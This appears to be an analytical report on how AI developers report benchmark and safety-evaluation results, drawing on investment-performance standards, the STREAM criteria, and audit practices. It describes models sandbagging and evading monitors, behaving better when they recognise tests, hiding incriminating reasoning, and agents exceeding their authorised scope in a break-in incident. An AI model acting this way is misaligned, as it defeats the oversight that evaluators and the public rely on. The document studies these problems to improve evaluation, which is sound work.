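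OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the test's 731 public tasks are broken. The best score on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Since only about 70% of the tasks are sound, a model scoring 80.3% must have passed some broken ones. Some of the broken tasks have weak tests that accept incomplete repairs.

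Anthropic still reported SWE-bench Verified for Opus 4.7 after OpenAI had stopped reporting it. Under a disclosure rule, Anthropic could continue, with a note on the benchmark's known faults.

### The Grok 3 chart

A developer has even more freedom when it adds a rival's score to the chart. When xAI launched Grok 3 in February 2025, it published a chart in which two versions of the model beat OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. Only the Grok bars included the gain from a majority vote over 64 attempts. OpenAI employees objected. On single attempts, both versions of Grok scored lower than o3-mini.

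Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, answered that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts, although those compared OpenAI's own models with one another. His complaint was reasonable, but it didn't make xAI's comparison fairer. OpenAI has also been inconsistent on AIME. It scored o1 by a vote over 64 attempts and o3 by a vote over eight. For GPT-5 it dropped the vote and added tools, and it warned against comparing those results directly with results obtained without tools.

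Comparisons that mix test settings spread easily because journalists copy them. *Budget for Reasoning to the Token*, an article on the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, lists GPQA Diamond scores of 84.8% for Claude with several parallel lines of thinking, 84.6% for Grok 3 with a vote over 64 attempts, and 79.7% for o3-mini at high effort. The article labels each score correctly, but readers still can't tell how much of Grok 3's five-point lead over o3-mini would remain if both models had one attempt, or if both had 64.

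### What investment firms may compare

Investment rules are stricter about such comparisons. In finance, a benchmark is an index or other measure against which a firm compares its returns, so it serves the same purpose as a competitor's score in a model card. CFA Institute's *Guidance Statement on Benchmarks for Firms* (2021) requires a benchmark that reflects the investment strategy, with returns for the same periods as the firm's own. Firms should choose the benchmark before the period begins. If they change it later, they must disclose the date and describe the change. A change meant mainly to make the firm look better violates the spirit of the standards.

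Investment fees provide the closest parallel to the Grok chart. In one of CFA Institute's sample reports, a group of accounts earned 7.51% in 2020 before the manager's fees and 6.46% after them, while the benchmark earned 6.30%. The accounts beat the benchmark by 1.21 percentage points before fees and 0.16 after. If the firm deducted an imaginary one-point fee from the benchmark but no fees from its own accounts, the benchmark would fall to 5.30% and the lead would grow to 2.21 points.

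GIPS forbids that combination even if the firm labels both numbers. CFA Institute says disclosure isn't enough to keep such a presentation from being misleading. It takes the same view of an extra benchmark that a firm adds only because its returns look good beside it.

An AI standard could adopt both prohibitions. A developer that shows its own score with 64 votes would have to show the rival's with 64 votes too, or use single attempts for both. If it has no comparable score for the rival, it can run the test itself or leave the rival's bar out of the chart. It should also choose its rivals by a stated rule, such as the best model that each main competitor sells on launch day, since a developer can make its model look better by comparing it with a weak one.

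The parallel with investment fees is weaker for computing cost. A firm can subtract a fee from a return because both are percentages of the same money, but a developer cannot subtract $1,900 of computing from a score of 84.6%. The developer can only print the cost beside the score and let buyers decide whether the extra points are worth it.

### One number or two

Scores are hard to compare when developers use different set-ups, but requiring a single set-up could hide what a model can do. One proposal is for developers to report two scores, one from a common set-up and one from their own.

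MLPerf, a series of speed tests for AI computers, already separates its results in a similar way. In its closed division, every entrant must run a model equivalent to the reference model, so that differences in results come from the machines and their software. In the open division, entrants may change the model or retrain it. The organisers publish the two sets of results separately, so open results need not be ranked against closed ones. A similar rule for model cards would fix the scaffold instead of the model, because its purpose would be to compare models.

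A common set-up leaves fewer explanations for a difference in scores. Epoch AI warns that a developer who customises the scaffold for each model may end up tuning it to the benchmark. A common set-up is also practical. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) describes how the benchmark's maintainers ran the current models with one small agent whose prompts are public. Willison welcomed the results because they weren't self-reported by the companies.

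The main objection to a common set-up is that it can be unfair. Developers train their models to use particular tools, and a model trained with one file editor may do badly with another. Most customers will use the model with the tools it was trained on, so a score with unfamiliar tools is of little use to them. Epoch AI partly agrees. It considers a standard scaffold usually sufficient for comparing models, but thinks that measuring the limits of their abilities requires leading products such as Claude Code.

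A common set-up may not be neutral either. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic built a minimal scaffold that left as much control as possible to the model and included a tool for command-line work. A similar common set-up would probably suit Anthropic's models, while a more elaborate one might suit another company's. Results collected by Batzner and colleagues suggest that the best scaffold can differ even between models from the same company. On CORE-Bench Hard, replacing the test's own agent, CORE-Agent, with Claude Code reduced the cost for both Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, but it raised the accuracy of one model and lowered that of the other.

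These are good reasons not to rely on the common score alone, but they don't justify leaving it out, because reporting only one score can mislead some buyers. Suppose model A scores 72% under the common set-up and 80% under its developer's, and model B scores 74% and 75%. A company that wants to build its own software around a model has some reason to prefer B, while one that plans to buy the developer's finished product should probably choose A.

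Buyers can also use the gap between the numbers to judge how much a result depends on the software around the model. GPT-6 Astra's 37-point gap on ARC-AGI-3, for example, shows that its result depends on that software a great deal.

The benchmark's maintainers should choose the common set-up and publish it before the developer tests its model. If there is no common set-up, the developer should report one score and state that it comes from its own set-up. The developer should also report the cost of each score, because a better scaffold can save money without improving accuracy. On CocoaBench, GPT-5.4 reached the same accuracy with two scaffolds, but one was cheaper and faster. In tests of dangerous abilities, a common set-up with weak tools can also make a model look safer than it is.

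### Four templates and what they ask for

Researchers have already written forms for much of this information. Their names are confusingly similar, but the forms describe different things:

| Template | What one record describes | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Every Eval Ever (Batzner and colleagues) | One test run | Who ran it, which model and how they reached it, settings, what the score means; answers to each task are optional |
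| Evaluation Cards (Reuel and colleagues) | A result, with information on the benchmark and model | Temperature and output limit; for agents also the harness, plan and limits |
| EvalCards (Dhar and colleagues) | One model | Languages, types of input and output, benchmark, metric, prompting method, safety tests, outside risk assessments |
| Eval Factsheets (Bordes and colleagues) | One benchmark | 27 questions on its origin, scope, data, method and reliability |

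Every Eval Ever is the best starting point for a rule about test conditions because it keeps a separate record for each run. It also marks whether a high or a low score is better, which matters when the same card reports both coding ability and toxicity. Eval Factsheets would save developers from describing a well-known benchmark again in every card. None of the four would be enough alone, and cost is poorly covered. Batzner and colleagues write that cost is still hard to work out from their records, and Dhar and colleagues leave it for a later version.

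All of these templates allow fields to be left blank, and many are. In the records that Reuel and colleagues examined, the limit on output length was missing for 95.6% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and the temperature for 93.9%. For agents, the plan and limits of the test were always missing. The typical benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation they looked for. Batzner and colleagues found the temperature in 23% of records on average, but they gave each of 31 reporting formats equal weight so that a few large, poorly documented sources couldn't dominate the result.

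In their case studies, Dhar and colleagues tried to fill in their form for Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 from its public documentation. They found a score for all 13 capability benchmarks but could not establish the metric or the prompting method for any of them.

More complete forms would still not reveal every difference. Batzner and colleagues repeated 14 tests on three models and compared the answers with the official records. Most agreed well. In one test, the same recipe had selected different questions because the order of the rows in the data had changed. In another, the official run of one model had recorded empty answers and scored them as zero. They could see these problems only because they had the results for each task.

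Filling in forms is less of an obstacle than it used to be. Batzner and colleagues supply programs that automatically convert the logs of three widely used testing systems into their format. Repeating the tests to recover missing settings would be far more expensive. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* puts the cost of reproducing the team's collected results at up to $370,000, not counting agents, reasoning models or repeated runs.

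Government guidance is starting to take a similar approach. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued a first public draft of NIST AI 800-2, which gives advice on how to choose and run automated benchmark tests of language models and report the results. The guidance is voluntary, but a binding standard could borrow its definitions.

### What a developer may keep secret

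Developers will object that some of these details are trade secrets. American law protects information as a trade secret if its secrecy gives it economic value and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company's system prompt or scaffold code could easily qualify, since a competitor could copy either one and save months of work.

Readers seldom need that much. To interpret a score, they need to know that the developer used a special scaffold, what tools it provided and whether customers can get it. They don't need the code. The standard could therefore separate the facts that give a score its meaning from the techniques that produced it:

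| Condition | What the developer must disclose | What it may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The text, or a description and a version label | The wording of a proprietary prompt |
| Examples | How many, and how it chose them | Examples from private tests |
| Scaffold | Name, version and whether customers can use it | The code |
| Tools | Every tool, including web access | How an in-house tool works |
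| Reasoning effort | The setting, and whether customers can select it | How the setting works internally |
| Token or time limit | The limit, and how many tasks reached it | Nothing |
| Attempts | The number per task | Nothing |
| Combining answers | Average, any success, vote or selection | The design of a selecting program |
| Tasks | Number run and left out, with reasons, and the score if omissions count as failures | Private questions |
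| Grader | The type and version, and any checks by people | Answer keys |
| Cost | Average tokens per task, and their price to a customer | The developer's own computing costs |

A card that reports a score should state the number of attempts behind it, because a score from a vote over 64 attempts means something different from a score on one attempt. This is the hardest disclosure to defend against a claim of secrecy, since a rival might learn something from the number. But the developer chose to advertise the score, and if it wants to keep the number secret, it can leave the score out of the card and off the launch page.

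A version label lets a developer keep a prompt's wording private while showing readers when it has changed. If the label differs between two releases, part of any improvement may come from the new prompt. The developer should also mark each item it withholds as withheld. The records that Batzner and colleagues collect show when a setting is missing, so readers can't mistake it for the default.

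## Safety claims, where a low score can be the favourable one

An investment firm gains nothing by understating its returns, so GIPS guards mainly against figures that are too high. A developer reporting its model's knowledge of biological weapons has an incentive to understate it, because a low score can spare the developer expensive safeguards and a delayed release. It can get a low score simply by testing badly. Car makers have a similar incentive to report low exhaust emissions, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) mentions Volkswagen's manipulation of its diesel tests as a warning to AI companies.

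### Four claims that a model is safe

Developers make at least four different claims about safety, and the favourable score is low for some and high for others.

| Claim | Favourable result | How weak testing produces it |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks a dangerous ability | A low score on a test of that ability | Poor prompts, few attempts, or refusals that hide what the model knows |
| It refuses harmful requests | A high refusal rate | Requests that are easy to recognise as harmful |
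| It behaves as intended | Few cases of misbehaviour | Situations that give it little reason to misbehave, or that it recognises as tests |
| Its safeguards hold | Few successful attacks | Unskilled attackers, or too few attempts |

Evidence for one claim can invalidate the evidence for another. A model that refuses every question about anthrax has a perfect refusal rate and scores zero on a test of anthrax knowledge, but that score doesn't measure how much it knows about anthrax.

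Refusal rates also depend heavily on which requests the developer chooses. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that refused everything would score 100%, so readers need to know how often a model refuses harmless requests. OpenAI plots both rates in the Astra card. For one set of jailbreak tests in that card, OpenAI used prompts that attacker models had written to break its earlier models, and it notes that those models' lower scores are therefore expected.

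This kind of selection can show an improvement where there is none. If two equally robust models each fail on their own random 10% of prompts, and the tester keeps only the prompts that defeated the older model, the older model scores 0% and the newer one about 90%. OpenAI took half of its prompts from an attacker that it hadn't used to generate training data. That helps to show whether the new model's robustness carries over to unfamiliar attacks, but it doesn't remove the bias against the older model.

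An overall refusal rate can conceal a decline in one category. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 Instant compares its scores with those of GPT-5.3 Instant in eight categories. Two scores rose and six fell. Two of the declines were statistically significant, and OpenAI marked them with asterisks. Gore fell from 86.7% to 70.3%, and sexual content fell from 85.7% to 80.6%. OpenAI had also merged "harassment" into "hate" and renamed "violence" as "gore", which makes it harder to compare categories across cards.

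A safeguard's success rate against a single attack can be misleading because attackers can try again. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads), up from 96.23% for its predecessor. If attempts were independent, Astra would have an 81% chance of resisting 100 in a row, and its predecessor a 2% chance. Over 1,000 attempts, Astra's chance would fall to 12%. OpenAI's test of longer jailbreak conversations is more informative because it shows how the model's success rate falls as the attacker gets more attempts. A standard could require results by number of attempts for every claim about safeguards.

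### How a weak test hides an ability

A developer under-elicits a model when its tests fail to bring out the model's full ability. For most claims that a model lacks an ability, under-elicitation is a bigger danger than selective reporting, because a developer that never obtains high scores doesn't need to hide them.

Averaging repeated runs is the right rule for capability claims, but it can understate a danger. A model that completes a dangerous planning task in 10% of attempts has an average score of 10%, but an attacker who tries 20 times has an 88% chance of at least one success. That chance matters most when the attacker can tell which attempt worked. McCaslin and colleagues expect the mean and the maximum to be the most informative figures in most cases, since a single dangerous answer could do serious harm. The developer should also report how many attempts the maximum was taken from.

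Refusals can distort the score even more. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, found that Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of questions in some of its tests, and it corrects scores for refusals. If a model refuses 60 of 100 questions and answers 30 of the other 40 correctly, its raw score is 30% and its corrected score is 75%. The correction assumes the model would have done equally well on the questions it refused, which may be wrong if those were the hardest ones.

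Preventing the refusals is better. For the tests in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI turned off the filters that normally block hazardous biology questions. Helpful-only versions also prevent refusals, but the extra training sometimes damages them. McCaslin and colleagues note that OpenAI's o1 did better on two chemical and biological tests with its safety measures than without them. Developers should therefore test both versions and base the claim on the higher score.

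The test format can also hide progress. In OpenAI's card, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio later used the harder format it recommends, in which the model must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Scores on the easier format may have stopped rising as models improve.

The inclusion rule therefore has to be reversed for these claims. A developer that says its model lacks an ability should report the highest score from any valid set-up it tried, including abandoned early experiments. It should also report how much effort it put into raising the score and whether more effort was still helping. If doubling the number of attempts raised the score by five points, the developer hasn't found the model's limit.

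### When a dangerous ability is a selling point

Developers sometimes want a high score on a test of a dangerous skill. On its launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI listed a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, beside the model's achievements in mathematics. Security companies want a model that can find flaws, so a skill that triggers safeguards can also attract customers.

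OpenAI's model also scored 39.0% on a newer version of ExploitBench, which used vulnerabilities from the previous three months, and 42.4% on ExploitGym, a harder test. A developer could advertise the 100% to customers and use the 39% to reassure regulators. To prevent this, a standard should require any developer that cites a test of a dangerous ability in its marketing to report the same results there and in the safety section, with the higher and lower scores together.

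### The 28 criteria of STREAM

McCaslin and colleagues published the most detailed reporting standard for dangerous abilities in August 2025. STREAM stands for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". Its first version covers benchmarks of chemical and biological abilities, and its authors consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

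| Group | What the developer must report |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3) | The ability and threat that the test concerns; which scores would rule the ability in or out; an example question and answer |
| Construction and grading (9) | The number of questions; the answer format and scoring; who wrote the answer key and how they checked it. For human graders: who they were, how they graded and how far they agreed. For an AI grader: the model, its instructions, and any check against people or another grader |
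| Elicitation (3) | The version tested; the safeguards active and any attempts to get round them; the prompts, tools and limits |
| Performance (3) | The mean, maximum or other suitable figure; the uncertainty and number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline (5) | With human participants: who they were, how they scored, and their time, resources and incentives. Without them: the reason, and another point of comparison |
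| Interpretation (5) | The conclusion and its evidence; what would have changed it; a forecast of near-term performance; how long staff had to consider the results before release; notable disagreements |

Some criteria are alternatives, so no ordinary test has to meet all 28. A developer earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum and a full point for adding further details. For the criterion on example questions, one question with a sample answer earns half a point, and the developer earns the full point by also stating whether the question is typical of the test. McCaslin and colleagues also supply a three-page template and say that a few sentences are enough for many of the criteria.

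STREAM goes further than the general templates mainly in its last two groups. A reader who knows the prompt, the tools and the number of runs still can't tell whether a score of 60% is alarming. The forecast is also unusual. Users often find ways to get better performance from a model after release, so a model that tests just below a danger threshold may be above it within months.

The standard considers only what appears in a single document, so a developer can't rely on readers to look up the human scores in the paper that introduced the benchmark. It does not fully cover red teaming, in which people search for harmful behaviour, or uplift studies, which compare how well people do with and without AI help. According to the paper that proposes it, the standard would be fairly easy to extend to other subjects, such as cybersecurity.

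The third and most important limit is that STREAM grades the reporting, not the test, so a developer can get full marks for clearly describing a poor test. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using it directly to judge whether a model is safe. Reuel and colleagues worry that developers will present a high completeness score as proof of a rigorous evaluation, which is partly why they gave their own cards no grades or pass marks. STREAM does award grades, which makes this misreading more likely.

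One STREAM criterion requires developers to describe other important evidence behind their conclusion, but none requires a complete list of the tests they ran. A binding standard would need to require that list. STREAM would work best alongside the inclusion rules for benchmarks and runs.

### How three cards from 2025 compared

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of them graded the card independently, and all three then settled disagreements. One person did the first assessment of the Gemini card. The three sent their findings to the companies for comment before finishing.

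No card came close to meeting the whole standard. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test of laboratory protocols and 8 of 22 for a set of long biological questions. Claude 4's best result was 11 of 23, and Gemini's was 5 of 19.

The companies would have done much better if they had copied one another's reporting practices. For eight of the 23 criteria in the combined comparison, at least one card met the criterion fully, and for another eight, at least one card met it partly. Google was the only company to give labelled confidence intervals for its virology test, but it left out the human scores that the other two gave.

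This omission made a real difference. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether the improvement was worrying. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests, and on the other three it was plausibly within the margin of error. (For the virology test the comparison is imperfect, because the experts had taken a harder version.)

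None of the cards met the remaining seven criteria. They contained no example questions, no full account of elicitation, and no concrete statement of which results would have changed the conclusion. Anthropic described one private test as 33 questions on biological weapons, including specific steps in making them. A reader can't tell from that description whether the model had to recall facts or plan a difficult procedure.

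The comparison fairly shows what these cards contained, but it is a poor basis for blaming the companies, because all three cards came out before STREAM existed and STREAM's own designers graded them. Reed and colleagues chose cards that were among the most detailed of their time, so typical cards were probably worse. Their impression is that reporting has become more detailed over time.

Nobody appears to have published a STREAM assessment of the 2026 cards. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (November 2025) compares eight developers, but by different criteria. It credits Anthropic with running its final safety tests on the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also notes that the company did no testing for chemical risks, which a reader who saw only the detailed biology results might miss.

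### What "below the threshold" has to show

A developer that says its model is below a danger threshold should show that it set the threshold in advance and tried hard to elicit the dangerous ability. It should also show how the model's score compares with people's and how it used the scores to reach its decision.

Developers must set the threshold before the test, because it is easy to find reasons afterwards why a disappointing score doesn't matter. STREAM distinguishes scores that rule an ability out from scores that rule it in. A model that fails an easy test probably lacks the harder, dangerous skill, but passing it proves very little. Developers can therefore set a "rule out" score of, say, 60% and treat anything higher as a reason for more testing. They can register this threshold with an outside body before the test, and may still change their minds afterwards as long as they say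 so.

An invented example in STREAM illustrates how much elicitation can affect a score. A model scores 47.3% under standard conditions (95% confidence interval 42.1% to 52.5%) and 63.7% with a better scaffold, more time and the best of five answers (58.9% to 68.5%). If the rule-out threshold were 60%, only the first result would fall below it. A developer should have to show that the whole interval lies below the threshold under the strongest conditions it could reasonably expect an attacker to use.

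A human baseline can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is. Experts who are badly paid or short of time will do worse than they could, which makes the model look more dangerous. A developer could instead recruit exceptionally strong experts, so that its model scores below them but is still very useful to a novice. A small group of experts also gives an imprecise baseline. In another of STREAM's examples, 15 experts average 62%, with an interval from about 52% to 72%. Developers who can't afford a human study can compare their model with a more capable one, but if everyone does this, the accepted level of danger may rise with each release.

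The last step, from scores to a decision, is often the vaguest. OpenAI defines its Critical cyber threshold partly as the ability to develop working exploits for unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The words "many" and "hardened" don't specify a benchmark score, so the developer has to explain which tests it uses to judge them and how it combines the results. It could require, for example, that at least three of five named conditions hold before it assigns the higher risk level. Reed and colleagues found that Anthropic published a threshold for each test but did not directly explain how the results would combine. Mowshowitz's complaint about Anthropic's November 2026 card suggests that this problem persists.

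A single clear success can prove that a model has an ability, but even many failures may only mean that the testers were unlucky or unskilled. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote of the unreleased Astra that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time", and a month later it concluded that Astra had reached that level. A standard should let developers say "we cannot rule it out" on weak evidence, and require all four kinds of evidence only from developers who say they can rule it out.

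The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) is a good example of reporting a result with its conditions. Both models broke into a simulated company network in every completed run. The institute states prominently that it had disabled their cyber safeguards and that the results don't reflect public use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team defended the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. All these conditions make success easier, which suits a test of what the model might do at worst but not a prediction of what a customer could do to a real, defended company.

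News coverage shows why the typical result should be as prominent as the best one. The headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, is based on the fastest of 12 runs. The article also gives the median, 15.4 hours.

### Models that recognise a test

All of this assumes that the model performs as well as it can in tests. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in ordinary use. It might also deliberately do badly to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could underperform in tests without its monitors noticing. The newsletter Transformer quotes OpenAI's admission in the system card that if Astra tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

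OpenAI's evidence comes largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade the monitors, so it doesn't show that Astra sandbags on its own initiative, but it still weakens any claim that rests on a low score. High scores don't have this problem, because a model can't fake an ability it lacks unless it cheats.

A developer can at least report how often the model mentions being tested. Suppose a model voices suspicion in 300 of 1,000 tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 14 of the other 700. Its overall misbehaviour rate is 1.4%, and its rate when it voices no suspicion is 2%. The card should give both figures. If the model had also silently recognised another 200 tests and behaved well in them, the rate in the remaining 500 would be 2.8%, but nobody could calculate that from the model's written reasoning. OpenAI revised the Astra card to emphasise this limit, explaining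 that its measurement covers only the reasoning about graders and monitors that the model puts into words.

Evidence from real work is useful because the model is less likely to treat the situation as a test. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* gives guidance on analysing a developer's internal incidents, and on whether training may have suppressed evidence of worse misalignment. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal tasks for its coding agent, Codex, and found about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour with Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol. That is more persuasive than results from a handful of artificial situations, though the flags cover only what a monitor detected.

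Disclosure rules can't solve this problem, but they can limit how developers word their claims. Developers whose model may recognise tests can write that they "did not observe" a behaviour under stated conditions, but they shouldn't write that the model doesn't behave that way.

### "Our most aligned model"

Broad claims about alignment are harder to check than any single score. Campsie and colleagues give the example of OpenAI calling Astra its "most aligned model", a claim they say is much harder to compare than a coding result. On the Filipino version of the launch page, OpenAI calls Astra the most intelligent and most aligned model in the world. It would need results for its rivals' models as well as its own to support that.

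Next to the claim, OpenAI describes a test based on an incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases, and Astra did so in none. This is a large and relevant improvement, but readers need the number of cases to interpret the zero. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true rate could still be as high as almost 6% if there were no failures in 50 independent trials, or about 0.3% if there were none in 1,000.

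OpenAI's other results are more mixed than the slogan suggests. Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope and resisting malicious instructions, but it was less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. That weakens one of the main methods for checking its behaviour, so whether Astra is "more aligned" depends on the definition.

A standard could allow phrases such as "our most aligned model" but require the developer to name the models it compared, list the tests behind the claim, and put any important contrary result beside it. The claim would then become something like "better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope in our tests, but harder to monitor", which readers could check.

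### Details too dangerous to publish

Publishing some of the evidence for a safety claim would help attackers. A test of knowledge about weapons may contain correct instructions for making them, and a full report on jailbreaks would explain how to carry them out. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), recommends giving different levels of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as governments, and to the developers who have to fix the weaknesses.

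Full publication gives outside experts the best chance of finding mistakes. It is usually harmless for ordinary coding or mathematics tests, but the potential harm is too great for tests involving weapons or working attacks. Full publication also risks contaminating the test. ISED recommends withholding part of a benchmark for that reason, and in its view developers would have to withhold a large share to make much difference.

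Readers can learn more from a redacted public version than they might expect. STREAM includes a sample question on modifying a pathogen, with the pathogen's name and the procedure removed. Readers can still see that the question demands detailed laboratory steps, that it was about average in difficulty for the test, and how long the answer was. But they can't check whether the answer was right, and a developer could remove an embarrassing detail by claiming it was dangerous.

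Confidential filing solves part of that problem. The developer gives the complete report to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which can read the questions and judge whether the elicitation was serious. But if the developer publishes nothing, everyone else has to trust that body, and experts elsewhere can't point out what it missed.

The best arrangement is a redacted public report with the full version on file. Under a similar proposal from McCaslin and colleagues, a developer may omit hazardous details without losing marks if it gives them to an independent party and prints that party's statement in the card. The developer should give a reason for each redaction, and the statement should cover what the independent party read and whether the omitted material supports the published conclusion.

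The score, the number of runs, the threshold, the human baseline and the safeguards in force during the test should almost never be secret, because they reveal very little about how to build a weapon. A developer that wants to withhold any of them should have to justify this to the body that holds the full report.

According to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members of an international network of government evaluators agreed that evaluators should report the elicitation used in each test. They left open what to share when the details could help others reproduce a dangerous ability.

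## Who checks the report, and what a check can detect

A government institute that receives a developer's full confidential report still learns only what the developer wrote in it. If the developer ran a test ten times and mentioned only one run in the public version, the confidential report will probably mention only one too. A checker therefore has to look beyond the report. It can repeat a test, search the developer's records for omitted runs, examine the procedures that produce the reported numbers, or confirm that the tested model is the one released.

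Suppose a model averages 75% over ten runs of a coding benchmark, and the card presents the best run, 78%, as the average. An outsider who repeats the test will get about 75% and suspect that the reported score is too high, but won't learn why. An auditor with access to the records could find the other nine runs. An auditor who only reads the procedures might notice that nothing prevents staff from discarding runs, but that wouldn't prove that anyone did so for this card. Someone who compares the tested model with the released one will find nothing wrong, because they are the same.

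| Check | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a test | An invented score, or one well above what the model achieves | Omitted runs and benchmarks; small gains from luck |
| Auditing records | An omitted run that left a trace in the developer's systems | A run that left no trace |
| Auditing procedures | Missing or badly designed rules for recording and reporting runs | A deliberate breach of good rules; an error in one card |
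| Confirming the model | A score from a special version that customers can't get | Selection among runs of the right model |

A card can pass all four checks and still mislead readers. If the model saw the answers during training, repeating the test gives the same inflated score. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, also warns of models that recognise safety tests and behave better in them. A second tester could get the same misleading result from such a model.

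### How well developers' scores survive a repeat

Epoch AI compared published scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, with its own results for the same models. It used the best model it had tested from each of eight developers. Mistral hadn't reported a score for its model, so Epoch used a third party's figure that Mistral had endorsed.

| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Difference (points) | Epoch's standard error (points) |
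|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

Epoch divided each difference by the standard error of Epoch's own score. The largest ratio was 1.0, and a ratio would have to exceed 1.96 to count as a discrepancy at the usual 5% threshold. Epoch concluded that systematic overstatement is rare and found no evidence that developers had inflated these scores with majority votes.

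This is good evidence against invented or grossly exaggerated scores, but much weaker evidence against selective reporting. Google could have published a score up to 5.1 points above Epoch's without failing the test. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of two points, reporting the best of ten raises the score by only 3.1 points on average, which is within that margin.

Epoch's standard errors are also larger than this comparison needs if both sides used the same 198 questions. The errors are about what a test of that length produces by itself (3.1 points for Opus 4.1, against 3.2 in the table), and that part of the noise mostly cancels out when the questions are the same. If developers published their models' answers, a question-by-question comparison could detect smaller gaps. Of the seven developers that measured their own models, six got a higher score than Epoch did, and the average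 gap over all seven was 1.1 points. If neither side had an advantage, at least six of the seven would score higher about 6% of the time. This is at most a hint that developers' scores run high, and the reason may simply be that developers know better how to prompt their own models.

The comparison covers only one benchmark, so a good result doesn't confirm the scores on others. Meta's GPQA score for Maverick was confirmed, but its Arena score came from a version that wasn't available to download.

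### Running the tests elsewhere, or watching the developer run them

Outside organisations could run every published test themselves, instead of checking a few afterwards. The developer would give them access to its release candidate at least a week before launch and name the tests it wanted. The testers would run each test under a common set-up, and also under the developer's own on request, and publish all the results on launch day. A developer could also give the testers its private benchmarks to run on rivals' models. The crash-test programme Euro NCAP has rated new cars by common tests since 1997. It has changed the tests several times, and marks ratings from different periods as not comparable.

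This arrangement would stop developers from publishing their luckiest run, and would remove most of the differences in set-up between companies. A developer could still try forty benchmarks in private and then ask for the fifteen on which its model did best, unless the testers chose at least some of the tests. Testers can also make mistakes, as Artificial Analysis did when its scoring program failed to recognise some of Llama 4's answers.

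A cheaper alternative is for the developer to run the test while an outsider checks it. Database companies have done this for decades through the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), an industry body founded in 1988, when vendors were advertising speeds measured in incompatible ways. A vendor runs a TPC benchmark on its own equipment. For the main benchmarks, an independent, TPC-certified auditor then reviews the test and signs a letter attesting that it followed the rules.

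The vendor must also publish a full disclosure report, which includes the auditor's letter and lists the hardware, software, prices and settings in enough detail for someone else to rebuild the system and repeat the test. Competitors then have 60 days to challenge the result. They are good at finding faults because they understand the technology and have an interest in proving the result wrong.

In TPC-H, a test of complex database queries, the vendor runs the benchmark twice in a row and must report the lower score, so it can't benefit from picking the better of the two runs. But a vendor can spend months tuning its system and call the auditor only when it expects a good result, and the TPC doesn't require it to publish the earlier attempts. The TPC's auditors check the accuracy and conditions of a result, not whether the vendor has disclosed every attempt. An AI standard could copy the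 disclosure report and the challenge period almost unchanged, but it would need another way to find omitted runs.

### What an investment verifier does

Investment firms that follow the Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS) must include every qualifying account, so their checkers have to look for missing ones. GIPS recommends that firms hire an independent verifier but doesn't require it. According to CFA Institute's *Q & A Database*, the verifier assesses whether the firm's policies for maintaining composites, calculating returns and distributing reports comply with GIPS, and whether they have been applied throughout the firm. Verification gives no assurance that any particular report is accurate.

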